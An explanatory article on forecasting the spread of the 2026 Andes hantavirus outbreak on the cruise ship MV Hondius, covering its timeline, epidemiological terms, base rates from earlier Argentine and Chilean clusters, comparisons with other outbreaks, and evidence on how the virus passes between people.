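# Forecasting the spread of a rare animal-borne virus from a cruise ship

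## The 2026 outbreak on the MV Hondius and the terms needed to follow it

In April and May 2026, Andes virus infected 13 people who had travelled on the expedition cruise ship MV *Hondius*. Three of them died. Andes virus is a South American hantavirus, one of a group of viruses that people normally catch from rodents. It is the only hantavirus known to pass from person to person. By the time a laboratory found a hantavirus in one of the patients, on 2 May, passengers had left the ship at three islands, and some had flown home. Another 147 people, of 23 nationalities, were still aboard.

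Epidemic forecasting means estimating the probabilities of how far an outbreak will spread before the outcome is known. In early May, the question about the *Hondius* was whether the virus would stop with the people from the ship, infect a few of their contacts, or start a chain of cases that kept growing. It stopped with the people from the ship. This seems obvious in hindsight, but much of the public was unsure at the time, with COVID-19 in recent memory. A forecast can be judged fairly only by what the forecaster could have known on the day it was made, so the dates below matter as much as the totals.

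### Andes virus

The virus lives in the long-tailed pygmy rice rat, according to *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* (van den Berg, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of the outbreak. People catch it by breathing in or touching the urine, droppings or saliva of infected animals. Cleaning out an infested building is a typical way to be exposed, and most patients live or work near forests, fields and farms, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026). An infection that comes from an animal is *zoonotic*. Epidemiologists call each such infection an *introduction*, whether or not it starts a chain of human cases. Many introductions in Argentina and Chile have ended with the first patient. When the virus has spread further, it has mostly spread through close and prolonged contact.

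The illness begins like many others, with fever, aches and an upset stomach. In some patients it develops into hantavirus pulmonary syndrome, in which the lungs fail and the patient goes into shock. There is no vaccine or specific treatment, so survival depends heavily on reaching intensive care.

The usual measure of severity is the *case fatality ratio*, deaths divided by known cases. *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel* (Naqvi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the report of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts it at about 40% for the pulmonary syndrome. The review *Andes virus reaches Europe* (2026) gives a range of roughly 20 to 40% for Andes virus. All such figures depend on who gets tested, since untested mild infections aren't counted. The disease is also rare. WHO (2026) counted 229 cases and 59 deaths from hantaviruses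 in the Americas in 2025.

Scientists first found Andes virus in Argentina in 1995, and the United States had an imported case in 2018. The largest earlier outbreak with spread between people, in Argentina in 2018 and 2019, gave epidemiologists a detailed record to work from. *Andes hantavirus aboard an expedition cruise ship* (Martins-Filho, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hondius outbreak as the first documented hantavirus cluster on a cruise vessel. Forecasters therefore had three decades of experience with the virus to draw on, but no record of how it spreads on a closed ship among passengers with an average age of 65.

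### From Ushuaia to the last quarantine

The *Hondius* left Ushuaia, in southern Argentina, on 1 April, bound for Praia in Cape Verde. A Dutch couple on board had toured Argentina, Chile and Uruguay by motorhome since November 2025, according to *Analysis finds no definitive link between hantavirus that caused cruise ship outbreak* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The man fell ill on 3 April. Symptoms take at least about four days to appear after infection, so he almost certainly caught the virus on land, though nobody has established where. No rodents were found on the ship.

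He died on 11 April, and no one tested him for anything. The ship was at Tristan da Cunha from 13 to 15 April, where one passenger left for good. Ten islanders visited the ship, two of them overnight, and six other people boarded for Saint Helena. The ship reached Saint Helena on 22 April and stayed two days. Van den Berg and colleagues count 32 passengers who left there, including the dead man, whose body was taken off, and his wife, who was by then ill too. She flew to Johannesburg on 25 April and boarded a plane for Amsterdam the same day, but got off before departure because she was too sick to travel. She died on 26 April.

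A British passenger who had had a fever since 21 April left the ship at Ascension Island on 27 April and was later admitted to intensive care in Johannesburg. *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak on a Cruise Ship, 2026* (2026), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes the diagnosis. Tests for common respiratory infections, malaria, fungi and legionella were negative. Doctors then considered the woman's travels in South America and how fast both patients had declined, and added hantavirus to the possible causes. South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases ran a test that detects hantaviruses in general, which came back positive on 2 May.

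That was 29 days after the first man developed symptoms. On the same day, a German passenger became the third person to die, and the United Kingdom notified WHO under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires countries to report such events. Sequencing had identified the virus as Andes virus by 6 May.

The ship lay off Praia from 3 to 6 May while aircraft took two sick crew members (the ship's doctor and a guide) to the Netherlands. It reached Tenerife on 10 May carrying 83 passengers, 60 crew and a medical team of four. None of them had reported symptoms. Disembarkation began that day and ended on 11 or 12 May (the accounts differ). Chartered flights took people home or to transit points. Twenty-five crew members and two medical staff then sailed the ship to Rotterdam, where it arrived on 18 May.

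The last five cases all came to light around or after the journey home:

- A French and a Spanish passenger tested positive on 11 May.
- A Canadian passenger fell ill under monitoring on 14 May.
- A Dutch crew member tested positive in quarantine on 20 May while feeling well, and developed symptoms a week later.
- A second Spanish passenger tested positive on 25 May, also without symptoms, and fell ill on 31 May.

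There were no more cases. On 2 July the WHO director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, announced that the last contact had finished quarantine, tested negative and gone home, according to People's Daily Online's *WHO chief says cruise ship-linked hantavirus outbreak "over"* (2026).

The final count was 13 cases, 12 of them confirmed by a laboratory. The other, the first man, remains a probable case because nobody took a sample. Three people died, a case fatality ratio of 23%. The virus infected 10 of 121 passengers (8%) and 3 of 61 crew (5%). These totals cover everyone on the company's list for the voyage, so they add up to more than the 147 people aboard in early May. There were no cases among people who had never been aboard.

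Health authorities had to follow far more people to be sure of that. Naqvi and colleagues write that the diagnosis took about four weeks, so exposed travellers had already scattered. Authorities monitored about 653 people from 33 countries, of whom WHO classed 317 as high-risk contacts and 336 as low-risk.

Of the 88 American contacts, 28 had been passengers on the ship and 60 had been on one of the two planes that the dying woman boarded on 25 April. All 88 completed 42 days of monitoring, and none had Andes virus. Naqvi and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that there was no risk, a caution supported by the fact that only 12 of the 60 flight contacts had been within two rows of the patient. In the Netherlands, 12 hospital and laboratory workers went into quarantine after handling a patient's specimens and waste without the proper precautions, and none became a case.

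### Terms for describing spread

The *incubation period* is the time from infection to first symptoms. Investigators rarely know exactly when someone was infected, but a traveller's movements sometimes narrow it down. The passenger who left at Tristan da Cunha in mid-April fell ill on 28 April. If he caught the virus from the first patient, who was ill from 3 to 11 April, his incubation period was between 17 and 25 days. The recorded range for Andes virus is 4 to 42 days, so an infected person can feel well for weeks before falling ill.

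The *serial interval* is the time between one person's first symptoms and those of someone they infected. Measuring it doesn't require guessing when anyone was infected, but it does require knowing who infected whom. The first man fell ill on 3 April and his wife on 22 April, which gives a serial interval of 19 days if he infected her. But they had travelled together for months, and if rodents infected them both, the 19 days are just the gap between the first symptoms of two unrelated infections.

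The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people one case infects in a given setting. Suppose ten people have a virus and R is 0.5. They infect five others, who infect two or three, and the chain dies out after about ten further cases. If R is 2, the same ten people infect 20, who infect 40, and the fifth generation has 320 cases. An outbreak tends to die out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1. R depends on how people live as well as on the virus, so a case sharing lounges and corridors with 146 others has more chances to infect someone than the same case alone in a hospital room. The *cluster size* is the total number of cases in a chain, including the first. For the *Hondius* it is 13, if a single introduction started the outbreak.

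An average can hide a great deal. The *dispersion parameter*, k, measures how unevenly transmission is spread over the cases, and the lower it is, the more a few cases cause most of the infections. Modellers usually describe the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution, in which the share of cases that infect nobody is

$$p_0 = \left(1 + \frac{R}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

When R = 1 and k is very large, cases differ only by chance in how many people they infect, and about 37% infect nobody. If R is still 1 but k is 0.1, about 79% infect nobody, and the rest infect nearly five people each on average. Most introductions then die out at once, but a few grow very fast.

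*Superspreading* occurs when one case infects far more people than the average case does. Seven people from the *Hondius* fell ill between 21 April and 1 May, 18 to 28 days after the first patient did. If he infected all seven, he was a superspreader. The timing makes that plausible, but van den Berg and colleagues still list the route of each infection as an open question, and some of the seven may have caught the virus from one another or from a shared source on land.

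A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the *reference class*. Most disagreements about base rates are about which past cases to count. If someone had wanted to guess how many of 13 patients would die, they could have started with the hantavirus patients reported in the Americas in 2025. Of those, 59 of 229 died, or 26%, which would mean between three and four deaths among the 13. Using the 40% in the CDC report would give about five. Three died, but 13 patients are too few to show which reference class was better.

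### What was known on 4, 8, 13 and 27 May

WHO published what it knew as of four dates in May. The last column of the table shows how many of the eventual 13 patients had already fallen ill by each date, based on the dates of first symptoms that van den Berg and colleagues later compiled.

| As of | Cases reported | Laboratory-confirmed | Deaths | Deaths as share of cases | Had fallen ill, on the final list |
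|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 7 | 2 | 3 | 43% | 8 |
| 8 May | 8 | 6 | 3 | 38% | 9 |
| 13 May | 11 | 8 | 3 | 27% | 10 |
| 27 May | 13 | 11 | 3 | 23% | 12 |

The apparent fatality ratio fell by almost half in three weeks, although the number of deaths did not change. It fell because the most severe cases were detected first and survivors were added to the count later. The 43% in the first bulletin therefore mostly reflected the order in which cases were detected, rather than how deadly the virus is.

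On 4 May, WHO (2026) knew that a hantavirus was involved but not which one. Two patients had tested positive and another five were suspected cases. Nobody knew whether passengers had come into contact with infected animals before or during the voyage, or at all, so the cases could have been separate infections from rodents rather than the result of spread between people. The couple had travelled in Argentina, which hinted at Andes virus. According to the same bulletin, that virus causes most hantavirus disease in South America and can spread between people to a limited extent. WHO rated the global risk as low.

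The list of seven also wrongly included a suspected patient who later tested negative, and it omitted two men who were already ill but had left the ship, one by then in Switzerland and the other on Tristan da Cunha. The bulletin dated the first man's symptoms to 6 April, but investigators later changed this to 3 April, which shifts any interval measured from the start of his symptoms by three days.

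By **8 May**, the virus had been identified and six of the eight cases were confirmed. WHO's working hypothesis was that the first man caught the virus on land in Argentina and that it then passed between people aboard. WHO rated the risk as moderate for the people on the ship and low for the world. It said more cases might appear among people already exposed, and advised 42 days of quarantine for high-risk contacts.

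The day before, the ship's operator had disclosed that 29 passengers left at Saint Helena on 24 April without any contact tracing, as reported in Associated Press' *Dozens of passengers left hantavirus-stricken cruise ship after 1st fatality* (2026). Some had been moving about freely for two weeks. However, all known cases were still among people who had been aboard.

By **13 May**, the passengers had gone ashore, and those at high risk were meant to be in quarantine. WHO (2026) listed 11 cases that day, including the French and Spanish passengers and an American with one positive and one negative result from two laboratories. (Further tests cleared the American, who came off the list on 15 May.) Virus genomes from different patients were nearly identical, which pointed to one introduction or very few. From this date on, the number to watch was infections among people who had never boarded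 the *Hondius*, which was zero on 13 May.

On 27 May, the number of cases among people who had not been on the ship still stood at zero. The three new cases, in Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, were all people from the ship whom authorities were already observing. WHO (2026) now had its own estimates of the mean incubation period, 22 days, and the reproduction number, which was 0.7 as of 22 May, below the level at which an outbreak sustains itself. More than 600 contacts in 32 countries and territories were being monitored. The 42-day period for those who had left the ship at Tenerife on 10 May ran until 21 June, so more than three weeks remained in which a fourteenth case could join the 13 already listed.

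## Choosing the question and the base rate

The question "How bad will it get?" is too vague for anyone to score the answers. In early May 2026, it could have meant how many people would catch the virus in total, whether anyone who had never boarded the *Hondius* would catch it, whether WHO would declare an international emergency, or whether a pandemic would follow. A forecast on any of these needs a threshold, a closing date and a source that will settle the answer.

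### Four questions about one outbreak

One workable wording of each would be:

| Question | Threshold | Closing date | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 16 or more, confirmed or probable | 2 July 2026 | WHO's outbreak bulletins |
| Cases among people never aboard | 1 or more; separately, 5 or more | 31 July 2026 | WHO's outbreak bulletins |
| International emergency | A formal declaration over hantavirus | 31 December 2026 | Statement by the WHO director-general |
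| Pandemic | 1 million cases from this chain | 31 December 2027 | WHO's case counts |

The question also has to specify which cases count. On 8 May, WHO (2026) was classifying people as suspected, probable or confirmed cases, or as non-cases. A probable case had symptoms, a known link to another case and a health professional's assessment, but no laboratory test. The first man is still classified as probable, so a question about whether there would be 13 confirmed cases would have resolved as no. The man on Tristan da Cunha remained a probable case for weeks because the island could do little testing. WHO (2026) reported him as confirmed only in July, after a laboratory in the United Kingdom had tested his sample.

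Case counts can also fall. CIDRAP's *Hantavirus outbreak reduced to 10 cases* reported that the total dropped from 11 to 10 after an American with conflicting test results was removed from the count. The question "Will WHO report at least 11 cases by 14 May?" would still have resolved as yes despite this revision.

"Never aboard" is hard to define precisely. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), a monthly update from a forecasting platform, described one of its questions as about "non-passengers", but the question's title on Metaculus referred to "non-ship cases". Three of the 13 patients were crew, so the count was three under the first wording and zero under the second. Ten people from Tristan da Cunha had also visited the ship. It isn't obvious whether cases among them would have counted, but nobody had to decide because none of them fell ill.

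The third question is whether officials at WHO will declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations. A PHEIC requires an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may call for a coordinated response. An event can meet that description with no prospect of a pandemic. WHO declared a PHEIC over polio in 2014 and kept it in force for more than a decade. Since September 2025 the Regulations have also had a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". A forecaster could use it in place of the million cases in the table, but that question would also be about a decision by officials.

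The answers differ by orders of magnitude because some outcomes need far more to go wrong. A sixteenth case required a few more people from the ship to fall ill. Five cases among people never aboard required the virus to get into households, hospitals or aircraft. A pandemic required those people to infect others, who then infected more, in many countries and faster than health workers could isolate them. If an outcome needs three more steps than another, and each has a one-in-ten chance, it is a thousand times less likely. On 15 May, Metaculus forecasters put 15% on five or more cases beyond the ship and 2% on a PHEIC over hantavirus that year. The chance of another pandemic like COVID was far lower than 15%.

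### The 339 earlier introductions

The best starting point for forecasting the size of the outbreak is the record of earlier introductions of the same virus. Nishiura and Amemiya (2026), in *Transmission potential of Andes virus from human to human*, collected eight studies from Argentina and Chile covering 1993 to 2019. They counted 339 introductions and 448 human cases. Their letter appeared on 20 May, but the studies were already years old, so a forecaster could have made much the same count on the day the laboratory result came in.

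| Final cluster size | Introductions | Reached at least this size | Share of all 339 | Share of the 44 with onward spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 295 | 339 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 29 | 44 | 13.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 4.4% | 34% |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Of the 339 introductions, 87% ended with the first patient infecting nobody, and two (0.6%) reached 16 cases or more. The 0.6% figure is the right base rate for a farmer in Patagonia who tested positive this morning and about whom nothing else is known. Once the farmer's wife has caught the virus from him, the right comparison is with the 44 introductions that spread at all, of which two (4.5%) reached 16 cases or more.

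The same table gives a rough first estimate of the chance of cases among people never aboard. Four of the eight patients known on 8 May had been ill ashore before the laboratory result of 2 May: two in Johannesburg, one on Tristan da Cunha and one in Switzerland. If each was as likely to start a chain ashore as the first patient in a past introduction, the chance that none did is 0.87⁴, or 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of at least one case among people never aboard. The chance of five or more such cases, from the same table, is about 3%.

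So moving the threshold from one to five cuts the answer by a factor of 13. The figures are crude. They leave out everyone who was still incubating the virus on the ship, which makes them too low. They also don't account for isolation, although the man in Switzerland, for example, isolated himself as soon as he felt ill.

### Starting from eight cases

By 8 May the *Hondius* had eight known cases, more than a typical introduction. If all eight traced back to the first man, as WHO supposed, the 295 isolated patients and the 42 clusters that ended at five or fewer cases were no longer comparable. Only two earlier introductions had reached eight cases, and they ended at 16 and 34.

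Both clusters reached 16, but two clusters are too few to justify a forecast of 100%. The usual 95% confidence interval for two successes in two tries runs from 16% to 100%. Laplace's rule, a correction for small samples that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives three out of four, or 75%.

The smaller clusters can help a little if the table is read as a series of doublings:

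- Of 339 introductions, 44 reached two cases (13%).
- Of those 44, seven reached four (16%).
- Of those seven, two reached eight (29%).
- Both of those reached 16, and one of them reached 32.

The chance of doubling again goes up as clusters grow, probably because a cluster that reaches eight cases has something unusual about it, such as a very infectious patient or a crowded place. Pooling the steps from four cases upwards gives five doublings in 11 attempts, or 45%. All five come from the same two clusters, so the evidence is weak. The table supports no stronger claim than about even odds of reaching 16.

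Even odds are still about 80 times the 0.6% for a new introduction. The *Hondius* count stopped at 13, which is consistent with a forecast of even odds but would have proved a forecast of 100% wrong.

The chance of a pandemic also goes up, and the size of the increase is easy to work out. Every pandemic passes eight cases on its way, so

$$P(\text{pandemic} \mid \text{at least 8 cases}) = \frac{P(\text{pandemic})}{P(\text{at least 8 cases})}$$

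The denominator is 2/339, and dividing by it multiplies the original chance by about 170. If a new introduction of Andes virus has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic, the chance after eight cases is about one in 6,000. The news from the ship was therefore a very good reason to expect a bigger cluster, but the chance of a pandemic could still be tiny after a 170-fold increase. Whether it was tiny depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is an assumption for the arithmetic.

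### Cases missing from the table

The 339 introductions are a sample. In *Ecological and Individual-Level Factors Associated With Hantavirus Cardiopulmonary Syndrome Notifications* (2026), Diethelm-Varela, Atero and colleagues report that Chile alone notified 886 cases between 2005 and 2022. That is about twice as many as the table includes for both countries over a longer period. Nishiura and Amemiya point out that doctors are more likely to miss a single patient than a large cluster. If so, the real share of introductions that spread is lower than 13%.

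In *Estimating the Potential Burden of Clinically Significant Hantavirus Cases in Argentina*, Kim and Donnelly used the *Hondius* to estimate how many severe cases go unrecorded. They reasoned that if a tourist who spent a few weeks inland could catch the virus, then rural residents exposed to the same daily risk all season must catch it fairly often. They estimated 292 severe cases from September 2025 to April 2026, against 90 reported. Because the signal came from one ship, the interval is wide, from 17 to 1,285, and includes the possibility that surveillance missed no cases.

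Case records can also miss mild infections. *Serological Evidence of Hantavirus Infection in Apparently Healthy People* reported antibodies in about 1% of the people tested in southern Chile. Toro, Vega and colleagues (1998), in *An outbreak of hantavirus pulmonary syndrome, Chile, 1997*, found three mild infections and one without symptoms alongside 25 patients with the full syndrome. Missing such people can make the virus look more contagious than it is, but can also make it look less contagious. If someone with an untested mild infection passed the virus from one patient to another, the records would show two isolated cases instead of a chain of three.

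The table has smaller flaws too. *Person-to-Person Household and Nosocomial Transmission of Andes Hantavirus, Southern Chile, 2011* (Martinez-Valdebenito, Calvo and colleagues, 2014) described a patient whose infection led to four others, but the row for Chile in 1995–2012 has no cluster larger than three. The row for the 1997 outbreak adds up to 33 cases, while Toro and colleagues reported 29 infections, including the mild ones. The three Chilean studies also overlap in time, so some patients may appear twice. Correcting any of these flaws would barely change the percentages.

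The choice of studies matters more. Guo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Superspreading Potential of Andes Virus Person-to-Person Transmission*, used only Argentine investigations with detailed contact histories and genetic evidence. Of their 88 clusters, 50 (57%) had no onward spread, compared with 87% in the larger table. Epidemiologists rarely investigate a lone patient that thoroughly, so a strict standard of evidence excludes mostly isolated cases.

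At the other extreme, Pennisi, Pinto and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of all kinds in *Person-to-Person Transmission of Andes Virus (ANDV)* (2026), comparing dates and places to avoid counting anyone twice. They found 2,221 confirmed cases and 135 documented secondary ones, or about 6%, compared with 24% in Nishiura and Amemiya's table.

How much this matters depends on the question. The first row below uses the table as it stands. The second assumes that Guo and colleagues' 88 clusters include both large outbreaks, and the third multiplies the isolated cases by Kim and Donnelly's central estimate of 3.2.

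| Count used | Share of all introductions reaching 16 | Share of those with onward spread reaching 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nishiura and Amemiya | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Nishiura and Amemiya, isolated cases × 3.2 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The values in the first column vary more than tenfold, while those in the second are nearly constant. By 8 May forecasters knew that the virus had probably spread between people on the *Hondius*, so they could ignore the argument about isolated cases.

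### What zero pandemics can prove

None of the 339 introductions started a pandemic. It is tempting to conclude that the chance is practically zero, but 339 is not a large number for this purpose. If each introduction has a chance *p* of starting a pandemic, and they are independent, then the chance of seeing none in *n* introductions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is approximately

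$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 339 introductions, it gives an upper bound of 0.9%, or one pandemic in every 113 introductions. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but the count alone can't rule it out.

A larger count lowers the bound. Every known infection can be counted for this question, because we don't need to trace a patient's contacts to know that the patient didn't start a pandemic. The studies that Pennisi and colleagues reviewed include roughly 2,100 cases that were not documented as secondary, which would lower the bound to 0.14%. National totals lead to a similar bound. The review *Hantavirus* lists 1,350 reported cases in Argentina and 1,028 in Chile by 2016, though not all were necessarily Andes virus. Including undiagnosed infections would lower the bound further.

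Adding isolated cases to the count doesn't help with the *Hondius*. It lowers the chance that an introduction starts a pandemic and the chance that one reaches eight cases by the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change. A long list of large clusters that all died out would help, but there are only two. Zero pandemics in two clusters gives an upper bound of 78%, which is too high to be useful.

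A forecast far below 1% therefore has to rest on how the virus spreads. A pandemic requires R to stay above 1 in ordinary life and in many places at once. According to Stanford Medicine (2026), the evidence suggests that transmission requires close contact with someone who already has symptoms. More than 80 health workers had unprotected contact with patients in the Argentine outbreak of 2018, and none caught the virus. By the rule of three, the upper bound on each worker's risk of infection was about 4%. William Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *Hantavirus likely to be fully contained but may take time, Hanage says* (2026) that the virus is deadlier per case than COVID but much harder to spread. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* simulated one infectious person arriving in an ordinary population and found that the outbreak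 was unlikely to pass 50 cases in four months.

However, R was about 2.1 early in the 2018 outbreak and fell below 1 only after isolation and quarantine began, according to *Hantavirus aboard MV Hondius*, an editorial in *Global Biosecurity*. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* reports that experts whom WHO convened on 15 May concluded that Andes virus is capable of self-sustaining spread between people.

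These findings are compatible with a low forecast for a pandemic, but that forecast now depends partly on health authorities doing their job. The virus can apparently keep spreading for a while among people who mix closely and don't know they should stay apart, and it has stopped when they found out. Authorities have time to act because about three weeks pass between one patient's symptoms and the next's. The forecast also depends on the virus not having changed, an assumption that Nishiura and Amemiya state openly.

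There is also a limit to how low a probability this kind of argument can support. If a forecaster sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the account is badly wrong, and a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic if it is, their probability of a pandemic should be at least one in 10,000. A lower forecast requires more confidence in the account, and further examples of farmers who infected nobody add very little confidence.

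### Crowded places, ships and other viruses

One objection to the whole table is that the *Hondius* should be compared only with crowded places, since most of the people in the table did not live on a ship. *Hantavirus Pulmonary Syndrome in the Americas Region* (2025), an alert from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), reports that the earlier person-to-person events happened mostly in homes.

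*Reproduction numbers of Andes virus vary according to social setting* (Amemiya and Nishiura, 2026) estimated R at 0.13 in households and 2.17 in settings such as parties and buses, so a base rate that ignores setting could mislead. But the second estimate is based on only seven patients who infected others, and its interval runs from 0.37 to 6.90. One of the seven was on the *Hondius*, so using the estimate to forecast the *Hondius* outbreak would be circular. Restricting the base rate to similar settings therefore leaves six patients to learn from. The alternative is to use data from other viruses.

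The 2020 COVID outbreak on the *Diamond Princess* was the first comparison that came to mind, but its infection rate would have predicted nearly three times the real number of cases on the *Hondius*. Both ships had shared indoor spaces, many older passengers and a crew who mixed with everyone. COVID infected 712 of the 3,711 people on the *Diamond Princess*, or 19%, according to *Hantavirus aboard MV Hondius*. (Gavi's *Hantavirus, COVID, norovirus, legionnaires'* gives 619, an earlier count.) Applying 19% to the 182 people on the *Hondius* voyage gives 35 cases.

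COVID spreads from person to person faster than Andes virus. In 2020, about five days passed between one person developing COVID symptoms and the next person developing them, so COVID could have gone through nearly six generations in the 29 days between the first man's symptoms and the laboratory result. Andes virus takes about 22 days, so it had time for little more than one generation. COVID cases on the *Diamond Princess* were also hard to find because about half of the infected people had no symptoms when they tested positive.

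The *Diamond Princess* is a poor comparison for the pandemic question because COVID was already spreading in China, which had more than 20,000 confirmed cases when the ship's quarantine began. The ship showed how fast COVID could spread indoors, but the pandemic didn't start there. In May 2026, there was no comparable outbreak on land.

**MERS in South Korea, 2015.** Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a much better match. People catch this coronavirus from camels, and it usually dies out after a few human infections. In May 2015 a man brought it home to South Korea from the Middle East and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak reached 186 cases and killed 38 people. One patient infected about 80 others in a crowded emergency department.

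Like the Korean outbreak, the *Hondius* outbreak involved a late diagnosis, a traveller, an animal virus with R normally below 1, and a closed space full of vulnerable people. The main difference was that Korean patients moved between hospital wards full of sick people, with relatives at the bedside, while most of the *Hondius* patients fell ill aboard or in isolation.

MERS should have made forecasters more nervous about total cases. The largest Andes cluster on record had 34 cases, but 339 recorded introductions are too few to show how large the worst cluster in several thousand would be, and the Korean MERS outbreak suggests that it might be well over 100. MERS should not have worried forecasters much about the other questions, because contact tracing and quarantine ended the Korean outbreak within months and WHO never declared it a public health emergency of international concern.

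**Mpox, 2022.** Mpox shows how a forecast based on past outbreaks can fail. Before 2022, it was also an animal virus with a record of short chains of human infection. Travellers had carried it out of Africa several times and infected hardly anyone, and the longest known chains had fewer than ten successive infections. A forecaster with a table like the one above would have given very low odds of a global epidemic. But in July 2022, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and the total passed 80,000 within a year.

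Earlier chains of mpox transmission were misleading because most had run through households and villages. In 2022 the virus reached sexual networks in which some people had many partners, and R there was above 1. The *Hondius* outbreak raised the same worry because a virus known mainly from rural homes had appeared in a new group of people, who were about to fly to more than 20 countries.

The mpox outbreak differed from this one in two important ways. Most people with mpox were well enough to go on meeting others, and many didn't know what they had, whereas a large share of Andes virus patients need intensive care. The sexual networks through which mpox spread also persisted, while the network on the *Hondius* broke up when the passengers went ashore at Tenerife and into quarantine. Andes virus could have spread as mpox did only if a passenger had carried it into another group that mixed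 as closely as those on the ship. The first sign of this would have been a patient who had never been aboard.

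## How Andes virus passes between people

The outbreak could spread to people who had never been aboard the *Hondius* only if someone from the ship infected them. To judge how likely that was, a forecaster needed to know what kind of contact passes the virus on, and at what stage of the illness. Epidemiologists have reasonable evidence on the kind of contact, but there is less evidence on timing, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

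### Saliva, droplets, air and surfaces

The virus could get from one person to another in several ways. Saliva or another body fluid can reach someone's mouth, nose or eyes during kissing, sex or nursing. Droplets from talking or coughing can land on a nearby person's face. Smaller particles can float in the air until someone inhales them. People might also pick up the virus from clothing, bedding or other things a patient has soiled.

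On 27 May, WHO was assuming that any of these might be happening, and it left open which was most important. It was more confident about the overall risk. Many patients in Argentina and Chile had infected nobody, which suggested that any one contact was unlikely to transmit the virus, and it clearly did not spread like measles. But WHO allowed that a few highly infectious people might infect others through less exposure than usual.

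The best evidence is for spread through body fluids. *Viral shedding and viraemia of Andes virus during acute hantavirus infection* (Ferrés, Martínez-Valdebenito and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 patients in Chile, and *Why Andes hantavirus is not the next SARS-CoV-2* (Bal, Sauvage and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Early in the illness, viral RNA, the virus's genetic material, was present in every sample of white blood cells and about 12% of saliva samples. RNA can remain after the virus is no longer infectious, so the Chilean team also tried to grow virus from 43 fluid samples that had tested positive. They succeeded with 18, including samples of saliva, urine and secretions from the nose and throat.

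So infectious virus reaches the mouth and nose, but much less reliably than it reaches the blood. COVID spreads much more easily, partly because the virus that causes it multiplies mainly in the airways, whereas severe Andes virus disease comes mainly from leaking blood vessels. Saliva is a likelier route than coughing in the first days of illness, because patients start to cough only at the end of the feverish stage, as Lázaro, Cantoni and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Clusters of Hantavirus Infection, Southern Argentina*.

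One man still had viral RNA in his semen 71 months after his infection. Pennisi and colleagues report that researchers also grew infectious virus from his samples, but Bal and colleagues, citing the same study, report that the researchers could not. Nobody has documented a recovered patient infecting a sexual partner, although no study was designed to look for it. The disagreement hardly matters for a forecast that closes within months.

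Evidence that Andes virus spreads through inhaled particles is mostly indirect. The virus can infect cells from the lining of human airways in a laboratory dish. In an experiment described in the Belfer Center's *Andes Virus*, a commentary by two epidemiologists, infected hamsters passed the virus to 45% of the healthy hamsters exposed to them. However, hamsters in close contact exchange saliva and urine as well as air. Close contact and shared air are also hard to separate in people. Gounder explains in *Can Andes virus spread through the air?* that this is difficult on a ship because passengers meet repeatedly in cabins, dining rooms and hallways. Anyone near enough to catch a droplet is also near enough to inhale smaller particles.

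People could plausibly catch the virus from contaminated surfaces, since they catch it from rodent droppings and urine in much the same way. *Andes virus reaches Europe* lists contaminated clothing among the possible sources of past infections, along with direct care of patients. But someone who washes a patient's clothes has usually spent time with the patient too, so it is hard to tell which exposure caused the infection.

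Hospitals provide a rough test of how easily the virus spreads, because staff spend a lot of time close to very sick people. In the Argentine outbreak of 2018, about 80 largely unprotected health workers escaped infection, including 45 who worked in intensive care, according to *Some Hantavirus Updates* on the blog deplatformdisease. Three other people caught the virus in hospital during that outbreak.

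Pennisi and colleagues found at least six studies with documented or suspected infections among health workers, typically after unprotected contact with a patient who had not yet been diagnosed. *Andes Virus Exposure and Nosocomial Transmission Events to Healthcare Personnel* (2026), a review of spread in healthcare, found seven events with 207 exposed people and 17 cases. Hospitals rarely publish reports of exposures that infect no one, so these figures probably overstate the risk.

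### El Bolsón and Epuyén

The two best-documented earlier outbreaks happened in Argentine Patagonia. In 1996, 18 people fell ill in an outbreak centred on El Bolsón, a town at the foot of the Andes. The patients included doctors, and one of them had treated a patient from the outbreak and worked in Buenos Aires, far from the forests where the rice rat lives. The outbreak provided the first clear evidence that Andes virus can spread between people. Researchers had previously believed that people caught hantaviruses only from rodents.

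Lázaro and colleagues later described the El Bolsón outbreak as the extreme case of the virus spreading between people. They considered whether the strain was unusually dangerous and contagious, or whether the virus had multiplied unusually fast in one patient. The difference matters for forecasting because a contagious strain could cause a series of large outbreaks, while an unusual patient could occur with any strain, but only rarely.

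An outbreak in 2018 and 2019 in Epuyén, a village in the neighbouring province of Chubut, showed more clearly how the virus passes between people. A man who had caught the virus from rodents went to a birthday party with a fever. The blog deplatformdisease recounts that he stayed for 90 minutes and infected other guests. Another patient kept up an active social life during the first days of illness and infected more people. Others caught the virus at a wake. It went through four generations of patients before the outbreak ended, with 34 confirmed cases and 11 deaths.

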